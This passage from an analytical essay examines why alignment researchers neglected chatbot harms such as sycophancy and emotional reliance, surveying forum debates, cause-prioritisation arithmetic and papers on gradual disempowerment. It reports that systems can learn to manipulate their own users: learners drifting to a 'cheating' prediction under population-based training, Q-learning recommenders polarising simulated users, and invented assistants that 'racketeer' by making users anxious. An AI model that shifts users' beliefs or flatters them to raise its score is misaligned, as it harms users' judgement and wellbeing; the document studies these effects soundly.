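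His main explanation was that researchers who hope to improve safety in parallel with capabilities don't have to deal with human safety problems yet and can "outsource it to the future". He found this strategy much more tractable than solving the full problem in one go, and took it to be the general approach of safety researchers who worked with machine learning. He said MIRI, Dai and Christiano did think about human safety problems because they were aiming to solve the full problem.

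The strategy is sensible if the problem arrives late. Researchers can test methods on existing systems, but not on a superhuman persuader that doesn't exist. Some of Dai's examples, such as sudden and enormous power, need very capable AI, but addiction and persuasive error only need a system that can get past a person's defences, perhaps at a moment when they are low. *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, by Vendrov and Nixon, opens with a similar remark from the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, that technology exceeds human vulnerabilities much earlier than it surpasses human capability. If safety was supposed to keep pace with capabilities, work on users' judgement was due by the time chatbots had a mass audience.

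Dai replied that there should at least be an acknowledgement that the postponed problem would need solving. Shah agreed, but said that writing publicly takes a lot of effort, which people put into their own research agendas. He guessed that most researchers would say in private that the problem was worth thinking about. Such agreement doesn't commit anyone to work on it later. The AI Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, has a page called *Human-AI Safety* that gathers posts on the subject. In April 2026 the page was still a stub, and the four posts at the top of its list were all Dai's. This is a crude measure, since relevant work may carry other labels, but it doesn't suggest that a research programme had developed around the idea.

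In a later interview, Shah gave a broader reason for optimism. He expected people to see problems in advance and solve them, because nobody wants to build unaligned AI. He also expected machine-learning researchers to find real solutions rather than patches that fail as systems grow. Researchers did see the problem with chatbots in advance, but the solution came late and was partial. OpenAI reported its large cut in sycophantic replies with GPT-5, almost three years after it released ChatGPT. The claim that nobody wants to build unaligned AI is also less reassuring when a company wants users to become attached to its chatbot.

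Shah mentioned that papers on this topic felt harder to publish. That probably explains some of the silence, although it doesn't show whether the silence was wise. An analogy between brains and classifiers is awkward to submit to a machine-learning conference without an experiment. Chatbots have since made evidence easier to obtain, because their users leave logs and some have hospital records. The people who published those records were mostly psychiatrists.

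### Whether reasoning protects people

Shah also thought the analogy was weaker than it seemed. He expected people's quick, intuitive value judgements to be "horribly wrong" outside current environments. But people can also reason explicitly and know something about the limits of their knowledge, which should help them notice adversarial examples. Explicit reasoning had generalised well to environments far from the one humans evolved in, whereas the examples that fool machines are very close to their training data.

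Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason towards what they already want to believe, or one can be so confident that it overrides the other. He thought the check might often be enough against other humans, with cults, conspiracy theories and Nazism as possible exceptions. He thought it was unlikely to be enough against something that optimised harder than humans do.

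Reasoning probably protects most chatbot users, but chatbots harmed some by influencing their reasoning. The man who became manic after taking drugs cited the chatbot's advice as one reason for refusing an antipsychotic. Dai had found it plausible that explicit reasoning eventually reaches correct judgements if people have enough time and chances to talk with friendly humans, but this man had stopped listening to his family, friends and doctors.

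Dai wondered whether very different systems could check one another, as intuition and reasoning do. Shah replied that adversarial examples tend to transfer between deep-learning models, so combining several mostly doesn't help. Allan Brooks's experience with two chatbots lends a little support to both views, since the second caught the first one's error but was also susceptible to it.

Another commenter asked what it could mean for human values to be vulnerable. A classifier is wrong when it mislabels a picture, but a person's values seem to be the standard we would check them against. This is a serious problem for Dai's examples of moral corruption. It matters less for many harms to chatbot users. Whether Ms. A could communicate with her dead brother, for example, is a question of fact. Emotional reliance is a harder case, because a user may sincerely prefer the life her chatbot has led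 her into.

### Comparative advantage

Christiano thought he and Dai disagreed little about the basic claim. He accepted that some inputs make people behave badly, that deliberating correctly is much harder than manipulating someone's values, and that better technology or policy might help. He had not stressed the parallel with security flaws in machine learning because the available solutions looked quite different. His remaining disagreement with Dai was "mild" and quantitative, and concerned the importance of various problems multiplied by how tractable they were at the margin. He supported work on human safety problems but had little doubt about what he himself should work on.

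Dai found this puzzling, because if people like Christiano shouldn't work on the problem, that might rule out almost everyone qualified to. Christiano answered that he was one of the main people pushing what he regarded as the most plausible approach to intent alignment, and had built up intuitions about it that he couldn't easily transfer to others. He said this gave him a strong comparative advantage there.

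This is a good reason for Christiano to have kept to his own work, but it doesn't settle who should have done the other work. Only one other participant in the thread mentioned having concrete research directions for studying failures of human judgement. Christiano's answer also fits chatbots less well than it fitted Dai's more philosophical examples. He had helped develop training on human feedback, which is a likely source of sycophancy. People with his background were therefore unusually well placed to work out why a chatbot flatters its users, even if they had no special skill in helping someone who had come to depend on it.

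### Overseers and users

In his newsletter for other researchers, Shah called the problems Dai raised real and neglected. The same issue listed Dai's posts under technical alignment, but put fairness, machine ethics and malicious use in a separate part headed "near-term concerns". In his summary of Dai's argument, Shah described video games and social media becoming more addictive as a "nearer-term example". He was using a problem that already affected people to illustrate a larger one that might come later.

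Shah hoped to solve human safety problems by training the people who oversee an AI not to have them. Christiano replied that his scheme distinguishes overseers, who help train the system, from users, whom it then serves. Training could make overseers more reliable, although most of their weaknesses would remain and the scheme would have to tolerate them. But an overseer can't replace the user whom the AI is supposed to help. In a chatbot company, the raters are overseers of a sort. If they were harder to flatter, the chatbot would be less likely to learn flattery, which would help users indirectly, but a sleepless user would still be exposed to the chatbot's well-meant mistakes.

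Christiano added that he usually imagined the overseer as something like a Google engineer and the user as something like a visitor to google.com. The visitor's AI would probably serve her imperfectly, because Google's engineers have imperfect motives. His definition of alignment referred to a single operator, but he separated the company from its customer when discussing how the training would work. Dai noted that such an AI would refuse some of the visitor's requests and would not let her modify it or shut it down. He asked why anyone should call it corrigible to her, instead of "helpful to the extent allowed by Google policies".

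That phrase, written nearly four years before ChatGPT, describes a commercial chatbot quite well. But the two men were trying to establish whether "corrigible" was the right word and whether Christiano's argument for it still worked. They weren't discussing how months with such an assistant might affect the user.

### An experiment on systems that change their users

Researchers could study a simpler version of Dai's problem in recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show people on sites such as YouTube and Facebook. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, considered a recommender that its designers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by making better predictions or by changing its audience so that clicks are easier to predict, either because less predictable users leave or because the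 interests of those who stay change. The paper's term for any change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs is "auto-induced distributional shift".

Such a change can be good, as when a collision alarm alters the crash data by preventing crashes. In news recommendation, though, Krueger and colleagues would often regard it as cheating, because the designers specified accuracy as the goal but not how the system should achieve it.

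They built a small test of when a learning algorithm will cheat in this way. At every step, the learner predicts two random numbers, called the lever and the target, and its loss is its squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction without cheating is zero for each. The lever always has a variance of 1. The target normally has a variance of σ², but if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the lever, the target's variance falls to zero on the next step and the learner can predict it perfectly.

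An honest learner has an expected squared error of 1 on the lever and σ² on the target, for a total of 1 + σ² per step. A learner that cheats by always predicting just over 0.5 for the lever adds about 0.5², or 0.25, to its error there, but has no error on the target from the second step on. Its total is then about 1.25 per step, so cheating reduces error whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. If σ² is 1, for example, the honest learner's expected error is 2 per step and the cheating learner's is about 1.25.

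Ordinary training didn't produce the trick because gradient descent adjusts each prediction to reduce the error on the current step, and on that step 0.5 is a worse guess than zero. The benefit of guessing 0.5 comes a step later, and the training update doesn't take it into account. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to cheat is present but hidden.

They then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains several learners side by side. At regular intervals, it compares their losses on the latest step, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly varies settings such as how fast each one learns. If one learner's prediction for the lever has drifted above 0.5, its target is now easy, so it does well in the comparison and the outer loop copies it. Adding the outer loop led to high rates of cheating in some cases, although the loss that the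 learners were meant to minimise had not changed.

Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation of news recommendation, where the outer loop produced earlier, faster and larger drift in users' interests. They had built the simulated users to change in response to what they saw, so the simulation doesn't measure how much real readers change. It shows only that a different training procedure can make a system exploit such changes more. They also tried rotating learners through different copies of the environment, so that none stayed long enough to benefit from the changes it made. This worked in the small tests but not in the news simulation.

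The distinction between hidden and revealed incentives is useful for analysing chatbots. If raters score single replies, training doesn't reward a chatbot for changing a user over several weeks. But if a company compares several versions of its chatbot, keeps whichever brings users back most often, and builds the next version from that one, the company acts as the outer loop. It could then select for a chatbot that makes users dependent, even if nobody intended that. Krueger and colleagues didn't model this case, but they warned that a system trained on human feedback could improve its score by making people's preferences easier to satisfy.

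### User tampering

Recommenders that plan ahead could manipulate users even without an outer loop. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied systems that learn by trial and error to maximise engagement over time. They took up Russell's concern that such a system might choose its recommendations partly for their long-term influence on what the user believes and wants. They use "user tampering" to mean manipulating a person's opinions to increase later engagement.

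Kasirzadeh and Evans explained the mechanism with two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics next. An accurate model therefore has to include each user's actual interests, which the recommender can't observe. Kasirzadeh and Evans added this hidden variable to a causal diagram, with one arrow from the user's interests to the next click and another from each recommendation to the user's later interests. The recommender can therefore influence future clicks by changing the user's interests, and no practical redesign of its records would prevent this.

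In a simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, a standard algorithm called Q-learning consistently learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations and then serve them political content that matched their new views. The simulation was far smaller than any real platform, and its users followed rules that the researchers had written. Kasirzadeh and Evans concluded that existing defences against systems that tamper with their own rewards were not enough to prevent such user tampering. Other researchers had mainly worked on principles for safer recommenders, but Kasirzadeh and Evans wanted to show why safer recommenders were urgently needed.

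### Recommender systems as a cause

Vendrov and Nixon had already tried to recruit people to the problem in May 2019, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, where members debate which causes would do the most good with limited resources. They argued that the most popular recommenders were optimised for clicks, time spent and similar measures that are only weakly correlated with what users care about. Their central examples of recommenders were Facebook's news feed and YouTube's homepage, but they also counted personal assistant software as a less central one. They hoped work on these systems would also help align much more advanced AI, and described their comparison with other causes as very speculative.

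Readers disagreed about whether there was anything to fix. An announcement on the forum praised the post for its coherent vision and its fascinating argument that these products share features with longstanding alignment problems. One commenter was unsure whether recommenders were a major problem. The commenter asked why anyone should blame them for distraction that might just as easily come from email, and argued that without a clear problem to fix, nobody could tell whether a given change would do good or harm. Another commenter, who had discussed the subject with people in many fields, including AI safety, reported that nearly all of them admitted after half an hour that they had overlooked it.

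The sceptical commenter made a fair point about evidence, but it applies only partly to chatbots. Logs like Ms. A's can't prove what caused an illness, but they are much more direct evidence than a correlation between screen time and attention.

The proposal did lead to further work. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) described changes to real recommender systems. Its co-authors included Nixon and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an alignment researcher who had worked with Russell on how machines can learn what people value. On the same forum, *Short-term AI alignment as a priority cause* mentioned addiction, loneliness, depression and suicide, but mainly as conditions that well-aligned recommenders might help to diagnose and treat, rather than ones a system might cause or worsen.

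### From recommendations to language

By 2021, some alignment researchers had begun studying systems that talk. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), by Zac Kenton and colleagues, cites studies of toxic text and gender bias, typical subjects of AI ethics, alongside work on reward modelling and on how machines can learn human goals. Kenton and some of his co-authors also worked on Weidinger and colleagues' survey.

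Some alignment researchers therefore did consider users. They described how a system could have an incentive to change its users, and a few demonstrated this on a small scale. But Dai's users were hypothetical, and those of Krueger and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh and Evans were simulated. Simulations can show that an incentive exists, but learning how a lonely or sleepless person responds to a system that acts on it would have taken months of studying real people. Knowing about the incentive also did not ensure that a researcher would later treat its effects as part of the job. Jan Leike, who wrote the 2020 paper with Krueger and Maharaj, went on to co-lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose announcement left addiction and overreliance to the company's other work.

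## What "near-term" meant and how priorities were calculated

Alignment researchers who left a problem to someone else often called it "near-term", a term with no settled meaning. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) compared how researchers used "near-term" and "long-term" in writing about AI's effects on society. They found that even a single writer could define the two terms by different criteria. In a guide to working in AI policy, for example, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those society is already grappling with, and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only or mainly when AI is much more advanced. Emotional reliance on chatbots meets both definitions if it exists today and gets much worse as chatbots improve.

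### Emotional reliance on four dimensions

Prunkl and Whittlestone concluded that the labels mixed four dimensions. The first two, capabilities and impacts, concern time: whether researchers study current AI or much more advanced systems, and whether they study immediate effects or much later ones. Certainty is about whether they prefer well-understood problems or accept speculative ones, and extremity is about whether they study effects of any size or only very large ones. All four are matters of degree, and they can vary independently; for example, a simple technology can have effects that last for generations.

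On capabilities, "near-term" fits emotional reliance well. A lonely person can come to depend on a chatbot that is nowhere near superintelligent.

When applied to impacts, "near-term" describes only the earliest harms. Dependence may set in within weeks, but a teenager who takes every quarrel to a chatbot could reach adulthood with little practice at making up with friends. Prunkl and Whittlestone warned that researchers who confuse advanced technology with long-term effects may neglect the long-term effects of current technology. Their examples were algorithms that entrench inequality and data-intensive products that change what people expect of privacy. They placed most of their own research in this area, mainly because others had neglected it. Lasting changes in how people form relationships would also belong in this area.

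The label "near-term" is most misleading about how certain the harms were. Standard near-term issues, such as data privacy, algorithmic bias and self-driving car accidents, were concrete and fairly well understood, but harm to chatbot users was neither. Weidinger and colleagues listed it as only "anticipated" in 2021, and psychiatrists still can't say how often a chatbot causes a psychotic episode rather than worsening one. Before ChatGPT, emotional reliance was too speculative to be a typical near-term issue but required AI too simple for a typical long-term one, so anyone who sorted problems into those two groups could easily have missed it.

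Losing a relative to suicide is among the most extreme things that can happen to a family. But researchers who prioritise extreme risks usually mean events that deeply affect a very large number of people, and by that standard even a few million distressed users are a small group.

### Presentists and futurists

The labels also described people. As Prunkl and Whittlestone recount, Seth Baum distinguished in 2018 between "presentists", who think attention should go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who think it should go to AI that could transform the world. A year later, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh described two seemingly separate communities, a near-term one concerned with immediate challenges that have "fairly clear players and parameters" and a long-term one concerned with less certain problems. Emotional reliance in 2021 involved clear players, a company and its users,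 but nobody knew its parameters.

Baum, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh all wanted to reconcile the two camps, which tended to dismiss each other's problems as distractions or as trivial by comparison. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought talk of two camps could itself cause misunderstandings. Their example was Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who argued against Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on its arriving soon. The two sides actually disagreed about how important the risk was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

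Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, also point out that "near-term" can belittle people by suggesting they are short-sighted, while "long-term" can sound self-congratulatory because it implies farsightedness. Like Häggström, they doubt that "long-term" is accurate. They think "near-term" is no better, because bias and discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future.

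This complaint is about connotations, so it doesn't show that alignment researchers ranked the problems wrongly. A label that implies a ranking does make it easier to skip the argument for that ranking, but many alignment researchers had an argument, and it deserves to be judged on its merits.

### How effective altruists compare causes

Longtermism gives priority to effects on the very long-run future, while neartermism gives priority to people alive now or soon. Both are views about whose interests should guide our choices, so neither corresponds exactly to a focus on near-term or long-term issues. A neartermist may worry mostly about superintelligence if she expects it to kill people alive today, and a longtermist may study today's chatbots if she thinks they will permanently change society.

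Effective altruists, the people Vendrov and Nixon had tried to recruit, usually compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. One common version makes these into three factors to multiply:

*good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% increase in resources) × (% increase in resources per extra dollar)*

The intermediate units cancel, leaving good done per dollar. The first factor is importance, the second is tractability and the third is neglectedness. An extra $10,000 is a 1% increase for a field that spends $1 million a year, but only 0.001% for one that spends $1 billion. So if two problems are equally important and tractable, extra money does more good on the more neglected one.

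Longtermism affects the first factor, importance, because counting all the people who would never be born makes extinction enormously important. However, researchers can rank extinction first without counting any future people, as long as they think the risk is high and falls within the next few decades. In 2022, Christiano put the risk from AI at 10 to 20%. In a world of 8 billion people, that is 800 million to 1.6 billion expected deaths among people alive today.

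Prunkl and Whittlestone mention other beliefs that affect priorities, such as the view that we have special obligations to people alive now, or that we should help the worst off first. They also quote the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has landed there. Ng's objection is about tractability, in that the severity of a catastrophe doesn't matter if nothing we do today affects it.

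### A worked comparison

The following illustrative comparison uses published estimates of how many users show signs of distress, but the other inputs are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

Suppose a research programme cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.9%. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 8 million lives in expectation. This figure is an average over possible outcomes, since the programme has only a one in 1,000 chance of preventing extinction and saving all 8 billion.

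The best-known figures on harm to users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of active users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so these shares correspond to at least 1.2 million, 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* noted that this means millions of people a week, and the total is close to 3 million, minus an unknown overlap between the groups.

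OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but didn't update the rates. At the old rates, the three groups would have grown to about 1.35 million, 1.35 million and 630,000 people. The rates may well have changed, because OpenAI had since altered its models and expected its estimates to shift as its methods improved.

All three figures cover distress from any cause, not only distress that a chatbot caused. OpenAI also accepts some false positives to catch more real cases, and false positives matter a lot when a condition is rare. If a system flags seven users in 10,000 for psychosis or mania, and just four in 10,000 are healthy people flagged by mistake, most of its flags are false.

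To compare the two problems, we need a common unit, such as a year of healthy life. Suppose the average person alive today has 40 healthy years left. The 8 million expected lives are then worth 320 million healthy years. If the programme takes 1,000 researchers ten years, each saves 320,000 healthy years.

Suppose that 3 million users are in distress at any one time and that chatbots cause a tenth of these cases, or 300,000. If each of these people loses a fifth of their health for as long as the problem lasts, together they lose 60,000 healthy years annually. A team of 100 researchers that halves this loss for ten years saves 300,000 healthy years, or 3,000 per researcher. On these assumptions, a researcher does about 107 times more good by working to prevent extinction.

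| Assumptions | Healthy years saved per extinction researcher | Healthy years saved per user-harm researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 320,000 | 3,000 |
| Severity: chatbots cause half the cases, and each costs two fifths of a person's health | 320,000 | 30,000 |
| Tractability: extinction research cuts the risk by only 0.001 points | 3,200 | 3,000 |
| Neglectedness: the extinction programme needs 10,000 researchers, and the user programme needs 10 | 32,000 | 30,000 |
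| The severity and neglectedness changes together | 32,000 | 300,000 |

### What would reverse the ranking

Greater severity alone would not rank work on user harm above extinction research. Even if chatbots caused all 3 million cases, each person lost all their health for the whole decade, and the researchers prevented every case, each researcher would save 300,000 healthy years, slightly fewer than in extinction research. This leaves out deaths, which also take away years after the decade ends. Preventing 1,000 suicides a year would add 4,000 healthy years per researcher to the starting figure for user harm, more than doubling it, but extinction research would still save about 46 times as many.

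The assumption that extinction research cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points matters most and has the least evidence behind it. No experiment can measure a change in the probability of extinction. If the true effect were a hundred times smaller, the two kinds of research would be about equally valuable. The assumption is more plausible if the total risk is high. If the risk is 10%, researchers would need to remove a hundredth of it, which might be a realistic aim for a research field, but if it is only 0.1%, they would have to eliminate it entirely.

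Work on user harm looks more tractable. OpenAI reported that its October 2025 update produced 65 to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards than the version of GPT-5 it had released on 15 August. More than 170 clinicians helped with the research. Those who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 39 to 52% fewer undesirable replies from GPT-5, but they agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. A team can improve replies and measure the change within ten weeks, although better replies don't necessarily mean healthier users.

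Psychological harm to chatbot users has become much less neglected over time. When OpenAI's safety researchers began a study with MIT on users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the company had never studied the subject, according to a *New York Times* article that the MIT Media Lab republished. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models only in October 2025. An alignment researcher who took up the subject in 2021 would have been one of very few people working on it, and the first few people in a field can often do the most good. An extra researcher probably adds less now that companies employ clinicians and test for these failures.

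Much of the work outside the companies remains undone. In *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) blames the gaps in public knowledge largely on technology companies' deliberate secrecy. This secrecy makes the problem more neglected but less tractable, since independent researchers can't do much about it without access to conversations.

The table shows that a neartermist ranking depends on uncertain inputs. Changing two of them by a factor of ten in each column can reverse the ranking, and a hundredfold change in one can produce a tie. The ranking is far more robust under longtermism, because also counting 8 trillion possible future people makes preventing extinction about a thousand times more valuable, enough to rank it first in every row. A longtermist could therefore reasonably ignore the details of chatbot harm when choosing what to work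 on. A neartermist who accepted Christiano's estimate of the risk would probably still have chosen to work on preventing extinction, but had more reason to check the figures.

Some people would reject the comparison because they don't think a one in 1,000 chance of saving everyone outweighs harm that doctors can document. Bristow and colleagues also associate AI ethics with giving special weight to people who are already the most burdened, whereas alignment research tends to weigh everyone's interests equally. And the comparison only concerns where an extra researcher would do the most good. A company that sells a faulty product owes its customers a repair even if its engineers could do more good elsewhere.

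### Whether companies have a reason to fix it

Stephen Casper, a safety researcher at MIT, replied to Christiano in a post on how far alignment is separate from near-term applications. A commenter on the post suggested that near-term work is easiest to justify when a product is very widely used and companies have little incentive to fix its faults, and gave recommender systems as the most obvious example. In the commenter's view, near-term problems still had to compete on importance, tractability and neglectedness, and were often hard to assess because they were prominent and politically charged.

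A useful rule of thumb for neglectedness is that if a fault is costing a company money, the company will probably fix it without help from altruists.

Companion chatbots meet the first condition if we include general chatbots that people use as companions. A specialist app such as Replika reaches far fewer people than ChatGPT, but people also bring their personal problems to ChatGPT. About 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, and nearly half of those concern relationships and other interpersonal problems, according to an internal OpenAI document described in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026). These figures measure use, not harm, and Faisal took them from a newspaper report.

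The second condition is harder to judge. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence about what users reward. The study examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, had AI models rate each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common in conversations about personal matters, appearing in about 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

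Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the riskier reply higher. A company that follows such ratings has a reason to leave this behaviour uncorrected. Still, users who leave feedback may not be typical, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may want to defer to an AI.

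OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that this pull is real but limited. The company withdrew the model when it released GPT-5, then restored it after some paying users objected. According to OpenAI (2026), these users wanted more time to move tasks such as creative ideation to another model, and they also preferred GPT-4o for its own qualities. In January 2026, the company announced that it would retire the model again. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users objected again, partly to the newer model's colder personality, but only 0.1% of ChatGPT users were still using GPT-4o every day, and OpenAI went ahead. By then, the company probably cared less about keeping those users happy than about avoiding further trouble over the model.

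Chatbot companies faced legal risk over harm to users. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that plaintiffs had filed at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The settlement was about social media, but any company whose chatbot keeps teenagers talking will have noticed its size. Digital Trends also mentions two independent studies in which newer OpenAI models did better than GPT-4o or were less likely to reinforce delusions and encourage unhealthy dependence.

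Some fixes may cost a company very little. OpenAI tested "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that only become clear over time, and found no meaningful difference in users' preferences in everyday chats. But it had applied them only to self-harm and harm to others, which are the harms most likely to bring a company to court because they are sudden, visible and comparatively easy to connect to a conversation. There is much less evidence when a user gradually stops seeing her friends, and she may remain a loyal customer while it happens.

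Even for acute harms, an incentive to fix the fault doesn't guarantee a good fix. Common Sense Media, a non-profit organisation, tested OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers with more than a dozen accounts. The Korea Times reports that alerts to parents about conversations on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often came late or not at all, and that the chatbot did not reliably suggest a crisis line or professional help. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were active. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and none of them produced a timely alert.

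So the condition holds for some harms and products. Companies now have good reasons to reduce psychosis and suicide among their users, but weaker reasons to reduce emotional reliance, particularly if they sell attachment, as Replika seems to. Before the lawsuits, even the acute harms probably met the condition. The commenter's rule would therefore have supported alignment work on harms to chatbot users when most alignment researchers were leaving it to others.

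### Whether small harms add up to severe ones

Several researchers, including some who worry about extinction, have argued that harm to users and risk to humanity are connected, though the comparison so far treats them as separate. Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023), a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies, counts harm to individuals as "societal-scale" when it is widespread enough. It compares this harm to lead in food. No one notices the amount in a single meal, but the lead slowly damages people's mental health, and institutions depend on mentally healthy people.

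Two of their invented stories from 2023 describe chatbots much like today's. In one, a company releases a chatbot that helps people talk about stress, after a six-month trial in which users reported large benefits and almost no regrets. It becomes popular with more than half of people in their twenties. It often advises them to distance themselves from the cause of their stress, and because whole groups of friends hear the same advice, many leave their jobs or courses together. The company missed this in the trial because it hadn't recruited groups of friends.

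In the other story, an email assistant suggests replies and privately explains why it suggests them. It learns from whether users send its suggestions, and users send them more often when the assistant has made them nervous about offending someone. Over several years, a large part of the population becomes anxious and distrustful, although nobody designed the assistant to have that effect. Critch and Russell use the word "racketeering" for a system that creates problems for its users so that they rely on it more.

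Actual use is still far from what these stories describe. According to OpenAI figures reported by The Korea Times, teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours in a row. A minority could be badly affected despite the low average, but heavy use would have to be much more common to affect a whole generation.

Kasirzadeh, who had earlier worked with Evans on user tampering, extends the argument to existential risk in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She contrasts the usual "decisive" hypothesis, in which a very powerful AI causes a sudden catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions interact and gradually weaken markets, democratic institutions and trust between people. Once these systems are fragile enough, a modest shock could set off failures that spread from one to another until civilisation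 collapses permanently. AI manipulating people is one of the social risks that could contribute.

Researchers have typically separated existential from social risks by how widely the harm spreads and whether humanity could recover. If Kasirzadeh is right, this method fails because it is based on outcomes, and a harm that is small and recoverable today could still help cause one that is neither.

In the worked comparison, halving harm to users saved 300,000 healthy years directly. Extinction would take 40 healthy years from each of 8 billion people, or 320 billion in total. If protecting users also reduced the risk of extinction by one in a million, that would save another 320,000 healthy years, slightly more than the direct benefit. For a researcher on user harm to be as valuable as one on extinction under the starting assumptions, the reduction would have to be about one in 10,000.

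That is a small number, which makes the argument powerful but hard to trust. Nobody can show that emotional reliance on chatbots raises the risk of collapse by one in 10,000, or that it doesn't. Someone could make the same claim about loneliness, poor schools or bad journalism, which plausibly make a society less resilient too. Researchers would need some evidence that chatbots weaken society more than other problems do, or in a way that is harder to reverse, before they could use the accumulative hypothesis to set priorities.

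Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control through current trends and incentives alone, without a sudden leap in AI capabilities or hostile AI. As AI becomes better than people at more and more jobs, the economy, culture and governments would need people less. People currently influence these systems partly because the systems depend on them, so their influence would shrink until the systems no longer served human interests.

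Sharma and colleagues connect this to individual conversations. They expect people to face competition from teams of humans and AI assistants before competition from autonomous AI. If the humans in those teams hand their judgement over to the AI but the teams still win because they work faster, a growing amount of important work will express values that nobody in the team really holds. Sharma and colleagues measured temporary, personal disempowerment, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a structural kind that is much harder to reverse. The first could contribute to the second, but Sharma and colleagues don't test whether it does.

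The link is weaker for emotional reliance than for overreliance. Sharma and colleagues treat attachment and dependency as amplifying factors, which can make disempowerment more likely but aren't disempowerment themselves. Someone who is very attached to a chatbot, and even lonely, is not disempowered in their sense if she still sees the world accurately and acts on her own values. But a person may be disempowered if she lets a chatbot decide whether her partner is a bad person, even if she isn't attached to it.

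Other work on gradual loss of control gives chatbot users no particular role. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a scenario in which AI displaces people from their jobs until they can't afford to meet their basic needs. If most of the danger comes from lost work, making chatbots safer for lonely people would do little to reduce it. Researchers who accept gradual disempowerment could therefore rank harm to users below labour policy.

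Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to the scenarios themselves. He argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that worsens the risks and omit feedback that slows them, such as political opposition and social conflict. As a result, he says, they describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful resistance. He finds this implausible because people interpret and react to new technologies, and have often changed the course of those technologies.

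The history of chatbot harms gives Jedlička some support. Doctors published case reports on their patients, families sued, and OpenAI changed its models and retired GPT-4o. But he also lists attachment among the social mechanisms that could redirect the course of AI, and in this case users' attachment hindered the correction. People campaigned to keep GPT-4o, which critics had called sycophantic, and their first campaign succeeded.

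## How communities, funders and company teams kept the subjects apart

People in AI safety and AI ethics, who disagreed about priorities, wrote papers together, read each other's work and shared employers less than their common interest in harmful AI would suggest. This separation mattered most for subjects that neither community regarded as clearly its own, such as emotional reliance on chatbots.

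### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the separation. They collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI and machine learning in general, five cover language processing, and three specialise in safety or ethics.

They drew up 114 keywords for safety, such as "corrigibility" and "reward hacking", and 102 for ethics, such as "algorithmic bias" and "informed consent", and kept every paper that matched at least one. In a test on 225 papers, this filter had a false positive rate of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. They therefore used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to determine from each remaining title and abstract whether the paper was mainly about safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.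 Two people checked 120 of the model's classifications, and each agreed with more than 90% of them.

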